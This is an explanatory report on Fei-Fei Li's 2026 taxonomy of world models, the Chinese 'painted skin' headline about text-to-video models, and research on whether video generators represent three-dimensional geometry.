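# Fei-Fei Li's 2026 critique of text-to-video models and the "painted skin" label

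## What Li wrote and where the phrase "painted skin" comes from

In June 2026 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an essay on "world models", AI systems that represent or predict how an environment looks and behaves. Part of the essay criticises text-to-video models, which generate a video clip from a written prompt, often with reference images. Li argued that these models produce convincing pixels without explicit three-dimensional structure or reliable physics, so nobody can trust them to design a building or train a robot. On 4 June the Chinese outlet TMTPost summarised this argument in a headline, describing popular text-to-video as only "painted skin" (画皮, *huàpí*). The phrase comes from an old ghost story and does not appear in Li's essay.

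Li is a professor at Stanford University, best known for ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs. Her team cleaned and labelled about 15 million images at a time when most academics preferred to work on cleverer algorithms, and in 2012 the database set off the boom in deep learning, according to Huxiu (虎嗅), in *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026). Li, in *From Words to Worlds*, an essay of November 2025, shares the credit more widely: she lists ImageNet as one of three things that made modern AI possible, next to neural network algorithms and graphics processors. In early 2024 she founded World Labs with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. The company's product Marble generates three-dimensional environments that a user can explore, so Li was writing about a rival kind of technology. (The chipmaker AMD has since announced that it is buying World Labs.)

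Li thinks current AI lacks what she calls spatial intelligence. In Stanford HAI's August 2026 interview, *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, she defined it as the ability to perceive, reason about and act in three-dimensional space. Her essays add the ability to generate such spaces. People use spatial intelligence to judge the shrinking gap between a bumper and the kerb, or to pour coffee into a mug without looking.

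"World model" is harder to define. Fortune's *'Godmother of AI' and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, describing it as something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" and complaining that the term is becoming a buzzword. Li similarly defined it in August as a system that builds an internal representation of an environment and uses it to predict what happens when someone acts there. An ordinary text-to-video model does not clearly meet that definition, since it turns a prompt into a finished clip in which nobody can act. The June essay uses the term more loosely and counts such a model as one kind of world model.

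### The essay of June 2026

World Labs' essay *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) appeared on 3 June on Li's Substack newsletter and on the company's website, and Li announced it on X. The Substack version carries Li's name, while the company's list of posts, World Labs' *Research & Insights*, credits the "World Labs team". Li writes in the first person, as "the World Labs team and I", so it is fair to treat the argument as hers, though it is also the company's.

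Li said she wanted to clarify the term "world model", which she called "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI today". Her examples of things that share the name were a video model that produces gorgeous but impossible flames, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine that simulates combustion accurately. She proposed classifying models by what they output. Renderers output pixels for people to look at, simulators output a description of the world that people and programs can compute on, and planners output actions.

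Text-to-video models are renderers, which developers optimise for visual plausibility rather than physical accuracy. Li's example is a model that turns a prompt into a cinematic drone shot over a city. The buildings can seem perfect from the air, but "try to drive through the city below and they fall apart". She says this happens because the model has "no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure" and generates what a viewer would see rather than what is there. She objects specifically to using these models as a stand-in for the physical world. She concedes that renderers are by far the most commercially mature of her three kinds, and writes of their success: "The technology is real, and the markets are real." She also counts her own company's interactive video model, RTFM, as a renderer, alongside Google's Genie 3. However, she offers no measurements to support her objection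 and names no text-to-video product that fails the drive through the city, so the essay leaves open whether the models of 2026 do fail it.

Much of this builds on *From Words to Worlds*, which Li published on 10 November 2025 and adapted for TIME the next month as *Spatial Intelligence Is AI's Next Frontier*. She argued that spatial intelligence is AI's next frontier and that world models are the way to reach it. A world model, she wrote, should generate consistent worlds, accept many kinds of input, and output the next state of the world when given an action. She complained that AI-generated clips "often lose coherence after a few seconds", a problem that longer and steadier clips would solve. She also objected to the design of current video generators, which, like language models that take in images, typically cut their data into one- or two-dimensional sequences. Li thought this made simple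 spatial tasks, such as remembering how a room looked an hour earlier, needlessly hard. In the June essay, her objection shifts from how a model handles its data to what it outputs.

However, Li had already outlined the later argument in November, when she wrote that a universal world model must be able to output "an explicit, observable state" of its world, in addition to whatever it holds internally. She added that researchers were still exploring whether to represent geometry implicitly or explicitly, which suggests that she chose the word "explicit" deliberately in the June essay.

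The two essays describe RTFM differently. In November, Li cited it as progress beyond ordinary video models because it uses "spatially-grounded frames" as a memory of the scene. By June, she classed it as a renderer, a model without explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure. Both descriptions can be true, since a memory of frames tied to places is not the same as geometry that a program can measure. But a model can evidently have some spatial organisation and still be a renderer by Li's definition, which is somewhat hard to see from the picture of a collapsing city.

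### The ghost story in the headline

The technology and business outlet TMTPost (钛媒体) published *李飞飞万字长文刷屏*, which contains a summary of Li's essay, then a Chinese translation, then the English text. "Painted skin" appears in the headline and in the summary, where a subheading calls the renderer a visual magician who can only "paint skins" (只会"画皮"的视觉魔术师). The phrase appears in neither the translation nor the English original, so it is not Li's. The article is bylined to a contributor account, 硅谷Tech_news, and a notice at the foot marks the content as AI-generated without specifying which parts. A language model may well have coined the phrase.

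The phrase is the title of a tale by Pu Songling, who wrote the nearly five hundred stories of *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio* in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. A scholar named Wang meets a beautiful young woman with nowhere to go, takes her into his house and begins an affair with her. A Taoist priest warns him that an evil spirit has hold of him, and he does not believe it. Then he comes home to a bolted door, looks through the window and sees a green-faced monster with teeth like a saw. The woman was a human skin with pretty features painted on it, and the monster had been wearing it. When Wang tries to drive the creature off with a charm, it tears out his heart. The priest finally beheads it, rolls up the skin and takes it away. (Wang's wife gets him his life back, by a method too disgusting for most summaries.)

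The online dictionary Chinese Notes defines *画皮 (畫皮) huàpí* as a painted skin that turns a monster into a beauty. In modern Chinese, the phrase is a stock expression for duplicity, describing someone who looks human but is a demon underneath. Political writers have used it of foreign powers and the Gang of Four, and people also apply it to quack remedies and counterfeit phones.

The idiom fits Li's argument in one way. Wang learns the truth by looking from a place the monster had not prepared for, much as Li's viewer learns it by leaving the drone's flight path and driving down a street. But the idiom also implies deceit and a hidden monster, and neither is in her essay. The monster paints the skin to fool Wang, whereas a renderer in Li's account openly does what its makers built it to do, and people pay for it. The tale also puts something dangerous behind the surface, while Li's complaint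 is that too little is there. A film set, with painted fronts and no rooms, would have been a closer comparison.

### How the wording changed in Chinese

Other Chinese outlets covered the essay on 4 and 5 June without the ghost story. DeepTech's article, which Sina Tech (新浪科技) carried as *李飞飞最新长文* (2026), presented it as a useful sorting of terms and added that it was of course also a product manifesto for World Labs. Phoenix Tech (凤凰网科技) carried two more translations, *李飞飞看不下去了！亲自下场"辟谣"世界模型* (2026) by the outlet Zhidongxi and *李飞飞最新万字长文* (2026) by the outlet Z Finance. The Shanghai news site The Paper ran an abridged version by a reporter, Jia (贾利略), as *李飞飞长文拆解世界模型实现路径* (2026).

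The table compares the headlines with the treatment of two phrases in Li's text. Li writes that renderers have "no explicit understanding" of three-dimensional structure and that, because they aim at plausibility, "that ceiling matters".

| Article | Gist of the headline | "No explicit understanding" | "That ceiling matters" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TMTPost, summary | Viral text-to-video is only "painted skin" | they do not understand 3D structure | an extremely fatal limitation |
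| TMTPost, translation | as above | no explicit understanding | a very fatal ceiling |
| Sina Tech (DeepTech) | Everyone claims the term, so we need a taxonomy | no explicit understanding | this ceiling is important |
| Phoenix Tech (Zhidongxi) | Li has had enough and steps in to debunk world models | no explicit grasp | this sets the limit of their ability |
| Phoenix Tech (Z Finance) | Rendering, simulation and planning are merging | no explicit understanding | this ceiling is important |
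| Jia (The Paper) | Li dissects the routes to a world model | they do not grasp 3D structure at all | left out |

Only TMTPost called the ceiling "fatal", but Jia's article also dropped the word "explicit". Jia's article is sober and presents the passage as Li's own text, lightly cut, yet it makes the claim even stronger. The missing word matters more than the ghost story. A network can carry information about depth and shape in its internal activations without ever outputting a mesh or a depth map. Finding such information would refute the claim that video models do not understand three-dimensional structure, but it would not refute Li's sentence. Radical Ventures, an investor in World Labs, kept the qualifier in a one-sentence summary above its excerpt from Li's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models*, so even a short summary can include it.

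TMTPost also turns Li's classification of world models into a test of which ones are "real", saying in its summary that a real one must learn the structure of space and time. Li had written that world models in general learn that structure, and had then listed renderers as the first of three kinds. By TMTPost's test the renderer seems fake, so it is easy to call it a "painted skin". TMTPost also calls the renderer's surface "highly deceptive", and nothing in Li's passage corresponds to that. In the August interview with Stanford HAI, Li summed up her view as "appearance isn't the same as accuracy". She said a renderer might produce a beautiful picture of a new hospital wing without capturing whether the structure is sound. In the same answer, she called renderers valuable for architecture, design and virtual training.

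The other half of TMTPost's headline promises readers the real "trillion-scale" opportunity (万亿级风口). The figure comes from Li's essay, where she wrote that NVIDIA's Omniverse, a platform for simulating places such as factories and warehouses, targets an addressable market that NVIDIA estimates at more than a trillion dollars. An addressable market is the total a company could sell if every potential customer bought, so the number is neither revenue nor a forecast, and NVIDIA has an interest in its being large. The estimate is also for Omniverse's market, and is little guide to how much of that market AI-generated simulations like Marble's could win. TMTPost's translation keeps the words "the company estimates", but its summary drops them and presents the trillion to investors as the market for simulators in general. Li's wording allowed for this broader reading, since she introduced the figure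 by saying that the commercial surface area of simulation "is enormous".

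## Pixels, state and actions: the distinction behind the critique

Li's contrast between what a viewer would see and what is there is much older than video models. She takes it from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and seeing what happens. Textbooks in that field have for decades used the same diagram, formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

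### The loop

A POMDP describes an agent (a person, a robot or a program) dealing with a world it cannot fully see. At each time step t:

1. The world is in a state s(t), a complete description that includes every object, position, velocity and property.
2. The agent receives an observation o(t), such as a video frame, drawn from O(o | s(t)). The function O gives the probability of each possible observation when the world is in that state.
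3. The agent chooses an action a(t).
4. The world moves to a new state s(t+1), drawn from T(s | s(t), a(t)). The function T gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action.
5. The agent receives o(t+1), and the loop continues.

"Partially observable" means that the agent gets the observation o, never the state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. If a cup's mass affects what the cup does next, the state must therefore include the mass, even if no one can see it.

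An agent can still keep a belief, a probability for each state the world might be in. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, 2026) gives the standard rule for updating this belief. The agent uses T to work out where each possible earlier state would have led, then multiplies the probability of each resulting state s by O(o(t) | s), how likely that state was to produce what the agent has just seen.

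An ordinary text-to-video model takes a prompt and outputs a sequence of observations, o(1) to o(n). It receives no actions between observations and never outputs the state, s.

### Three kinds of output

Li sorts world models by the part of the loop they output. In its June essay, World Labs also names a "contract" for renderers and simulators, meaning what the user may expect. It names none for planners, so their guarantee in the table is only inferred from Li's definition. The last column follows the Shanghai team, who matched her categories to the mathematics.

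| Kind | Output | Who uses it | What it must guarantee | Part of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renderer | Observations, as pixels | People looking at them | The picture looks right | O |
| Simulator | State | Architects, designers, filmmakers and game developers; also robot controllers, autonomous vehicles and learning agents | Geometry holds up under inspection and objects obey Newton's laws | T |
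| Planner | Actions, given an observation and a goal | Robots and other agents | The action serves the goal | The choice of a(t) |

Text-to-video models do not fit the renderer's row exactly. The function O takes a state and produces a view of it, as a camera does. A text-to-video model starts from a sentence, so it has to generate both the scene and what happens next in it. The second task is part of T, and the model does some of it, well or badly, even though it outputs only pixels.

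The word "state" is also imprecise. Li defines it as a complete description, but any real simulator outputs only part of one. World Labs' Marble, for instance, outputs collision meshes, which are surfaces that a physics engine uses to compute contact between objects, but a mesh by itself does not include a mass.

### Two identical cups

Suppose two cups look identical, but one has a mass of 0.1 kg and the other has a steel disc hidden in its base, which brings its mass to 0.4 kg. Both stand on a table with a friction coefficient of 0.5, which for simplicity is the same whether a cup is resting or sliding. Someone pushes each cup sideways with a force of 1 newton.

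Friction can resist a push of up to the coefficient times the mass times the acceleration of gravity. For the light cup, this is 0.5 × 0.1 × 9.81, or about 0.49 N. That leaves 0.51 N to move 0.1 kg, so the cup accelerates at about 5.1 m/s² and moves about 10 cm in the first fifth of a second. For the heavy cup, friction can resist up to 0.5 × 0.4 × 9.81, or about 1.96 N, which is more than the push, so the cup doesn't move.

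In the loop, O gives the same picture for both states, but T gives different futures. If half of all such cups are heavy, a video model given only the first frame can do no better than show the cup sliding in half its clips and standing still in the rest. Every clip would look fine, and someone making an advertisement could use any of them, but a robot about to push a real cup needs to know whether that cup will slide.

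Explicit geometry would not help here, because a perfect mesh of one cup would match a perfect mesh of the other. Li complains that video models lack explicit three-dimensional structure and that their physics is unreliable, but a developer could solve either problem without solving the other.

It also matters whether the cup is real. A cup invented from a prompt has no true mass, so both futures are correct and the clip only has to be consistent. If the cup slid at the first push, it should slide at the second. Accuracy becomes an issue when the clip represents something real, as in both of Li's examples, designing a building and training a robot.

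Roboticists routinely deal with the cup problem. In *Learning Attentive Neural Processes for Planning with Pushing Actions* (2025), the state of a block combines its visible pose with hidden properties such as its centre of mass. A robot can learn about hidden properties by watching what happens when it pushes. But once the pushing stops, a sliding cup slows at 4.9 m/s² whatever its mass, so films of the two cups coasting to a halt would look the same. In PokeWorld, the simulated test in *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026), drag also slows an object at a rate that does not depend on its mass, so a simulated finger has to strike the object to reveal differences in mass.

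Jin and Chou (2026), in *IMPULSE*, measured how much a few test pushes help a model predict the result of another. They simulated T-shaped blocks that looked alike but differed in friction, bounciness and resistance to turning. Their model predicted the output of V-JEPA 2, a video encoder that turns frames into lists of numbers, one second into a new push. It predicted these numbers rather than pixels. When the model also had a summary of three earlier test pushes, its error on 512 new blocks fell by 11.6 to 12.8 per cent. There was no gain at the moment of contact, but it grew afterwards, as one would expect if hidden properties affect the picture only through motion.

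Jin and Chou also found that, with a standard design, giving the model the true physical properties improved its forecast by only 6.9 to 7.8 per cent. The gain roughly tripled when they changed how the model turned an object's predicted position into visual features. This was a small model in a two-dimensional world, so the result is weak evidence of how good commercial video generators are. But it suggests that a history of observations can carry information about state, and that a model can have such information and use it poorly. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) reports similar evidence from real footage, where V-JEPA 2's features carried information about an object's mass through its motion and not just through its appearance.

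### Cases that strain the categories

Genie 3, an interactive model from Google DeepMind, generates a world frame by frame while a user moves through it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) reported in *Genie 3* that its worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes without any explicit 3D representation. Li calls it a renderer, which is right judging by its output. But Genie 3 also predicts what follows from an action, which was central to Li's definition of a world model in August. Google DeepMind has tested it by having SIMA, an agent for 3D virtual worlds, pursue goals inside it. The pixels in that test were for a program, whereas Li defines a renderer's pixels as "meant for human eyes". On 27 October, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced its successor in *Genie 4*. The new model adds sound and more advanced physics, but its output is still a stream of observations, so it does not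 settle whether Li's label fits. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, objects can still drift or change over time and interaction lasts around a minute.

World Labs' own RTFM is a better fit for the renderer category than any text-to-video model. It takes one or more images of a scene and generates the view from a new camera pose, meaning a new position and orientation of the camera. When World Labs released it in October 2025, moving scenes were still a future extension. RTFM therefore had little of T to learn beyond the movement of the camera, and did roughly what O does. Yet World Labs' *RTFM* (2025), which calls the model a "learned renderer", also says that its internal activations "implicitly represent the world". So World Labs itself has described a renderer with a representation of the world inside it. (The company's next model, Atlas, outputs an explicit 3D scene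 as well as video, according to Rubloff, in *World Labs Announces New World Model, Atlas*.)

One part of a game engine stores and updates the shape, position and speed of every object, and another part draws the result. In Li's scheme this is a simulator with a renderer attached, so her categories seem to describe functions rather than whole products. She asks a simulator for both explicit state and correct physics, but a game engine can have the first without the second. For example, when a game character jumps a second time in mid-air, a programmer can look up the character's exact velocity even though the jump breaks the laws of physics.

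Some newer systems keep an engine's explicit state but use a generative model to draw the images. *PROWBench* (2026) tests whether those images match the state. They might not, even when the state is correct.

A model that outputs depth as well as colour is harder to classify. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a driving simulator built on Genie 3 that generates both camera images and lidar, the laser distance measurements that Waymo's cars use. Lidar readings are observations, since they come from a sensor and cover only the surfaces the laser reaches, but they are also explicit geometry that a program can measure. The model is therefore more than Li's renderer, but its output falls well short of a complete state because it does not include properties such as how heavy a parked car is or how slippery the road is. Waymo nevertheless uses it as a simulator, to test how its driving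 software handles rare events such as a tornado.

Other models have a state that only a program can use. Dreamer is a family of agents that train on their own predictions, and its state is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning to a person. Datawhale's *What Is a World Model*, a teaching summary of Li's taxonomy, calls Dreamer an implicit simulator, although Li's simulator is supposed to serve people too. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) goes further by allowing a world model to predict a physical state, an internal state or simply the next image. If an image can count as the state, the distinction between renderer and simulator mostly disappears.

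### The argument, premise by premise

Li does not set out her case against text-to-video models in numbered steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. Text-to-video models output pixels, and developers optimise them for visual plausibility rather than physical accuracy.
2. The models have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure.
3. So the worlds they show are not reliably accurate in geometry or physics, however good they look.
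4. Designing a building or training a robot requires accurate geometry and physics.
5. So nobody can trust these models to do either.

The conclusion follows from steps 3 and 4, but the inference to step 3 is a problem. Optimising for plausibility does not guarantee accuracy, but it does not rule accuracy out, since an easy way to make a falling ball look convincing may be to show it falling accurately. How often models do this has to be measured.

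Step 2 could support step 3, but whether it does depends on the word "explicit", which some of the Chinese versions dropped. Taken literally, step 2 is true of an ordinary text-to-video model more or less by definition, but it does not make the pictures wrong, just as a photograph is accurate without a mesh attached. On a stronger reading, step 2 says that the network contains no usable information about three-dimensional structure. That would be a good reason to expect errors, but nobody can establish it by pointing out that the model outputs pixels, because a model that outputs only pixels may still have that information inside it.

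The Shanghai team argue that the fundamental limitation of Li's taxonomy is that it classifies the "decoding" of a representation but leaves the representation itself undefined. In their view, a single internal model could produce pixels, state or actions, depending on what the user asked for. They therefore add a second axis for whether a model stores and predicts the world as images, compact internal states or explicit 3D structure. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the same two axes and treats these architectures as parts that developers can combine. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 has no single place on the Shanghai team's chart because it generates video in one mode, predicts the effects of actions in another and outputs actions in a third.

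Li has a reasonable reply, at least for buildings. An engineer has to check the width of a stairwell before signing off a plan, and can't do so if the geometry is only implicit in a network's activations. Nobody should therefore trust the model with the building, even if its geometry is right. The reply is weaker for robots. A robot in training can take in images through its cameras, so it may not need an explicit mesh. It needs its actions to have the same consequences in the generated world as in the real one. Li's conclusion about robots therefore depends much more on how accurate the models turn out to be.

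### Three projections of one understanding

Li would probably accept much of the Shanghai objection. In the June essay she calls her categories "three projections of a single underlying understanding", and says that rendering a world, simulating it and acting in it require largely the same knowledge. She also notes that robotics labs have used pretrained video renderers as the base for models that predict future observations and actions together. If the knowledge is shared, a good renderer may already have some of what a simulator needs, which makes the stronger reading of "no explicit understanding" harder to defend.

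There is some mathematical reason to expect this. The probability of a clip is a sum over the histories of states that could have produced it. A model that predicted clips perfectly would therefore have to behave as if it kept track of the state, at least wherever the state affects the pixels. Real models are imperfect and may rely on shortcuts, so we cannot infer from this how much of the state they track.

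But Li also overstates how much the functions share. She writes that a model which can draw a cup from every side should, at least in principle, also be able to predict what a push would do to it. The two cups are a counterexample, since they look the same from every angle but respond differently to the same push. Later in the essay she requires the model to truly understand the cup's geometry, material properties and response to force. This version is easier to defend, but a model that already understands how a cup responds to force is close to being a simulator. She also says that a model which masters only rendering cannot derive the other two functions. This is compatible with a single understanding behind all three functions only if such a renderer has learnt just part of that understanding, which is again a claim about what is inside the model.

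### The version for policymakers

In July 2026, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) presented the taxonomy to policymakers in an issue brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026). Li is one of its nine authors. The brief discloses that she runs World Labs and that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google.

The brief replaces the example of the city under the drone with a hospital wing, which Li also mentioned in her August interview with Stanford HAI. Zhang and colleagues warn that a renderer may not capture how people, materials or infrastructure would behave there. This complaint differs from the one about the city, because buildings that fall apart as you drive past are visibly wrong, while the picture of the hospital may be flawless. Even a photograph of a finished wing would not show whether it will stay up, so the example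 is about the limits of observations in general.

In the interview, Li also ranked the three kinds. A renderer makes a world "appear realistic", a simulator "goes deeper" and a planner "goes furthest". This ranking fits her co-author Russell Wald's policy argument that evaluation should become more rigorous as a system gets closer to physical action or safety-critical decisions.

Zhang and colleagues concede more than Li did in June on several points. They write that explicit simulation may be an important path to physical validity but "is not the only one", because some recent models learn rendering, dynamics and control jointly. This weakens the case against training robots with video models. They also list Marble among the renderers, although Li presented it in June as World Labs' first move into simulation. They warn that developers could easily game or outgrow rules that set a capability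 threshold for each category, so safeguards should depend on where someone deploys a system. Li said in August that the categories matter because governance should depend on "what the system actually does". The two positions are compatible if she meant the job a system does in practice rather than the type of model it is.

The brief calls mistaking realism for reliability the "visual plausibility trap". The worry extends beyond renderers. Zhang and colleagues call a world model's error "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong", which is closer to the ghost story than anything in the June essay. Their example is a learned model that understates how easily cars skid in rain. A car trained in it learns to drive too fast, and passes its test if it is tested in the same model. That model could output explicit state, with every speed and distance open to inspection,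 and still be wrong about how easily cars skid. In the interview, Li said rigorous field tests should still be required until the science of measuring world models catches up.

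## Whether video models represent three-dimensional space

Li's remark about the drone shot could mean that a video model has no explicit geometry, that it has no implicit 3D structure either, or that whatever geometry it has is too unreliable to use. An ordinary text-to-video model outputs only pixels, so the first claim needs no experiment. The other two are empirical, and one can be true without the other, since a model could have implicit 3D structure that is too unreliable to use. The summary in TMTPost (钛媒体) in effect denied implicit structure, while the collapsing city in World Labs' June essay is an example of unreliable geometry.

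### How a video model makes a clip

Many current text-to-video models are diffusion transformers. Wan2.1, a video generator from Alibaba, is a convenient example because anyone can download and inspect its weights. *VG3R* (2026) describes the smaller version of Wan2.1. The steps below follow that description, with numbers for an 81-frame clip at 832 × 480 pixels.

1. The model works on latents, a compressed version of the video. In training, an encoder turns the first frame into one latent frame and each later group of four frames into another, at an eighth of the original width and height. The clip becomes 21 latent frames of 104 × 60 positions. To make a new clip, the model starts from random noise with the same layout.
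2. The model cuts the latents into patches. If a patch covers 2 × 2 positions in one latent frame, there are 52 × 30 × 21 = 32,760 of them. Each patch becomes a list of numbers.
3. These lists pass through 30 transformer blocks. In each block, a mechanism called attention updates every patch with information from other patches, both in the same frame and in other frames, and from the prompt.
4. The last block outputs an estimate of how to make the latents less noisy. The program applies part of this correction and runs all 30 blocks again, typically dozens of times.
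5. A decoder turns the clean latents into pixels.

None of these steps outputs a depth map or a camera position. But the lists of numbers in step 3 have room for such information, and the model would have a use for it. Suppose the corner of a window appears in the first latent frame and the camera then moves left. To put the corner in the right place in the tenth latent frame, the network needs something equivalent to how far the camera has moved and how far away the window is. (It might also get by on rules of thumb, such as that things near the bottom of the picture are usually close and move fast.)

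### What a moving camera adds

A single image does not determine how far away anything is. In a simple camera with focal length f, an object of size S at distance Z has size f × S/Z in the image. A ball 0.2 m across at 2 m therefore has the same image size, 0.1f, as a ball 0.4 m across at 4 m.

If the camera moves 0.5 m sideways, a stationary object at depth Z shifts in the image by f × 0.5/Z, where f is the focal length. The small ball, 2 m away, shifts by 0.25f and the large one, 4 m away, by 0.125f, so a second frame distinguishes them. Video with camera motion carries geometric information that a single image lacks, and learning this information would help a network generate such video.

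Even then, video gives geometry only up to an unknown overall scale unless something in the scene has a known size. If the camera moves 1 m instead of 0.5 m, the large ball also shifts by 0.25f, and the two frames match those of the small ball exactly. The large ball would also shift by 0.25f if the camera moved 0.5 m and the ball rolled 0.5 m the other way, which is a good reason to test geometry in scenes where only the camera moves.

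The same formula helps explain how Li's city could look perfect from the air. Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a model draws a building 5 m too far away. When a drone 200 m from the building flies 10 m sideways, the building should shift by 50 pixels but shifts by 48.8, a difference nobody would notice. When a car 10 m from the building moves 1 m, the building should shift by 100 pixels but shifts by only 67, which would be glaring.

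The car would also pass shop fronts that the drone never filmed. The model has to invent those, and an invented shop front can be wrong only if it is later inconsistent with its first appearance.

### Geometry inside the network

The most direct evidence about implicit structure comes from probing. Researchers freeze a model, feed it data, and train a small network, called a probe, to predict some property from the model's internal activations. If a small probe succeeds, the activations probably contained the information in a fairly accessible form.

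Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, probed several video models for geometry. (This Li is Xiang Li, not Fei-Fei Li.) They added some noise to real footage, ran each video generator on it for one denoising step and recorded the activations at one layer. From the activations for four frames, a probe predicted depth, camera pose and the 3D position of every visible point, all in the coordinates of the first frame. Some of the footage circled single objects and some showed large, cluttered scenes. As controls, they also probed DINOv2, an image model that processed each frame separately, and Fast3R, a model trained on 3D data for this same task.

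In the table, point errors are relative to the size of the scene, and lower is better. The camera score, from 0 to 1, is how often the probe got both the camera's rotation and its direction of travel right, averaged over tolerances of up to 30 degrees.

| Model | What it learned from | Point error, objects | Point error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2 | Single images | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.245 |
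| V-JEPA | Video, without generating it | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | Video generation | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | Video generation | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.607 |
| Wan2.1 (14 billion parameters) | Video generation | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.660 |
| Fast3R | 3D data | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.637 |

Wan2.1 came close to Fast3R, the 3D specialist, on objects and beat it on scenes. Fast3R had an advantage on objects because its training data included the object dataset. DINOv2's result also fits the example of the two balls. Its depth error on scenes was lower than V-JEPA's, but its point error was almost twice as high. A model can guess depth from one picture by recognising things of familiar size, but it has to compare frames to place everything in a common set of coordinates.

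A probe can also learn to compute the geometry itself, which would make the model look better than it is. The DINOv2 control reasonably addresses this worry, because the same probe did much worse with that model's activations. Three other limitations are more serious. Huang and colleagues took their "true" geometry from another neural network, VGGT, though they let it use every frame. The information they recovered is also fairly coarse, since Wan2.1's camera score on scenes fell to 0.136 when they allowed errors of at most 5 degrees. Finally, they gave the models real footage, in which the geometry was already correct. A network might extract geometry from a finished video and still fail to keep the geometry consistent when generating a video from noise.

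In every generator Huang and colleagues tested, the middle layers gave the best geometry and the late layers did worse. The researchers suggest that late layers specialise in producing the colours of each frame, at the expense of 3D information. If so, a model could have decent geometry in its middle layers and lose some of it before producing the final frame.

It is also unclear whether bigger models will represent geometry better. Wan2.1's point error was 23 per cent lower with 14 billion parameters than with 1.3 billion, but CogVideoX's was 2 per cent higher with 5 billion than with 2 billion. The larger Wan2.1 was also trained on additional high-quality data, so its size may not explain the lower error. *Gen4U* (2026) found that training a large model purely to generate video gives it useful general-purpose features.

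*VG3R* turned the smaller Wan2.1 into a program that reconstructs a scene from a video. Its premise is that Wan2.1 has already learned a good deal about depth and camera motion, but in the wrong form. An existing method adapts Wan2.1 to output inverse depth (one divided by the distance), rescaled so that the farthest surface in the clip is 0 and the nearest is 1. In a room with surfaces at 1, 2 and 5 m, the inverse depths are 1, 0.5 and 0.2, which rescale to 1, 0.375 and 0. Converting these directly back into distances gives 1, 2.67 and infinity. Adding the right constant to the rescaled values first, here 0.25, gives distances of 0.8, 1.6 and 4, which have the correct proportions of 1 to 2 to 5. *VG3R* trains the network to predict that constant for each clip, and adds a component that reads camera poses from the middle and final blocks.

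The resulting program had 14 to 33 per cent lower depth error than VGGT on three standard sets of videos. It did worse on some other tests, and on one set of indoor scenes its reconstructed surfaces had about three times VGGT's error. This is weaker evidence than frozen probing about what Wan2.1 represented beforehand, because fine-tuning on 3D data can add such representations as well as expose them. But it shows that the step from implicit to explicit geometry can be fairly small.

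A model can also have information without using it. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (Ding, 2026) studied this in image models, using rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere. Each sphere's centre stayed at the same pixel as the camera moved, so a probe could not read the camera's direction from the spheres' positions in the image. In seven of eight models, a linear probe predicted the direction with an average error of 6 to 8 degrees, even from camera positions outside its training range. A network given only measurements of the visible shapes and shadows was off by 63 degrees at those positions.

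Ding then edited the direction inside one image generator, PixArt-α, to see whether the picture would rotate. The edit changed the objects but not the viewpoint. So a model can contain an accurate estimate of the camera's direction in a place that does not control the viewpoint. Video generators may behave differently, but Huang and colleagues made no such edits, so their study doesn't show how far the generators rely on the geometry that the probe found.

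The claim that video models have no implicit 3D structure is false for the strongest open models of 2025, and so is TMTPost's version of Li's sentence. Outsiders cannot probe closed models such as Google's Veo, because probing requires access to the activations. Still, it would be surprising if better generators had learned less about space than Wan2.1.

### Geometry in the finished clip

Someone who wants to use a clip cares about the picture, whatever the network represents internally. At the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, Chang, Liu and colleagues presented *How Far are AI-generated Videos from Simulating the 3D Visual World*, which introduced Learned 3D Evaluation (L3DE), a method for scoring how well clips simulate the 3D world. They trained a classifier instead of building a 3D model from each clip and measuring how well it fits, because software often cannot work out the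 camera's path in generated clips or in ordinary internet footage.

The classifier learned to distinguish 80,000 real clips from 80,000 generated by Stable Video Diffusion, an older open model. Each generated clip started from the first frame of a real one, so the two sets showed similar scenes. The classifier uses three cues: the look of each frame, the motion of pixels between frames, and estimated depth. A clip's score is the classifier's confidence that it is real. L3DE can also highlight the regions that mark a clip as generated, such as a basketball passing on the wrong side of the hoop.

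Real clips scored 0.9999 overall. The eight generators ranged from 0.51 for Luma's Dream Machine 1.6 to 0.89 for OpenAI's Sora and Kuaishou's Kling 2.1. On the depth cue alone, real clips scored 0.84 and the generators scored between 0.67 and 0.76. Kling came first by less than a thousandth of a point, and three of the nine authors work on it, so Kling and Sora are best treated as tied.

These scores show a gap, but they measure geometry poorly. The overall score correlated fairly well with how accurately software could reconstruct a scene from the clips (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), but for the depth cue the correlation was only 0.31. CogVideoX beat Sora on depth while scoring far below it overall. A classifier can also detect a fake from a flicker or texture unrelated to the scene's shape. In addition, all eight generators are now old.

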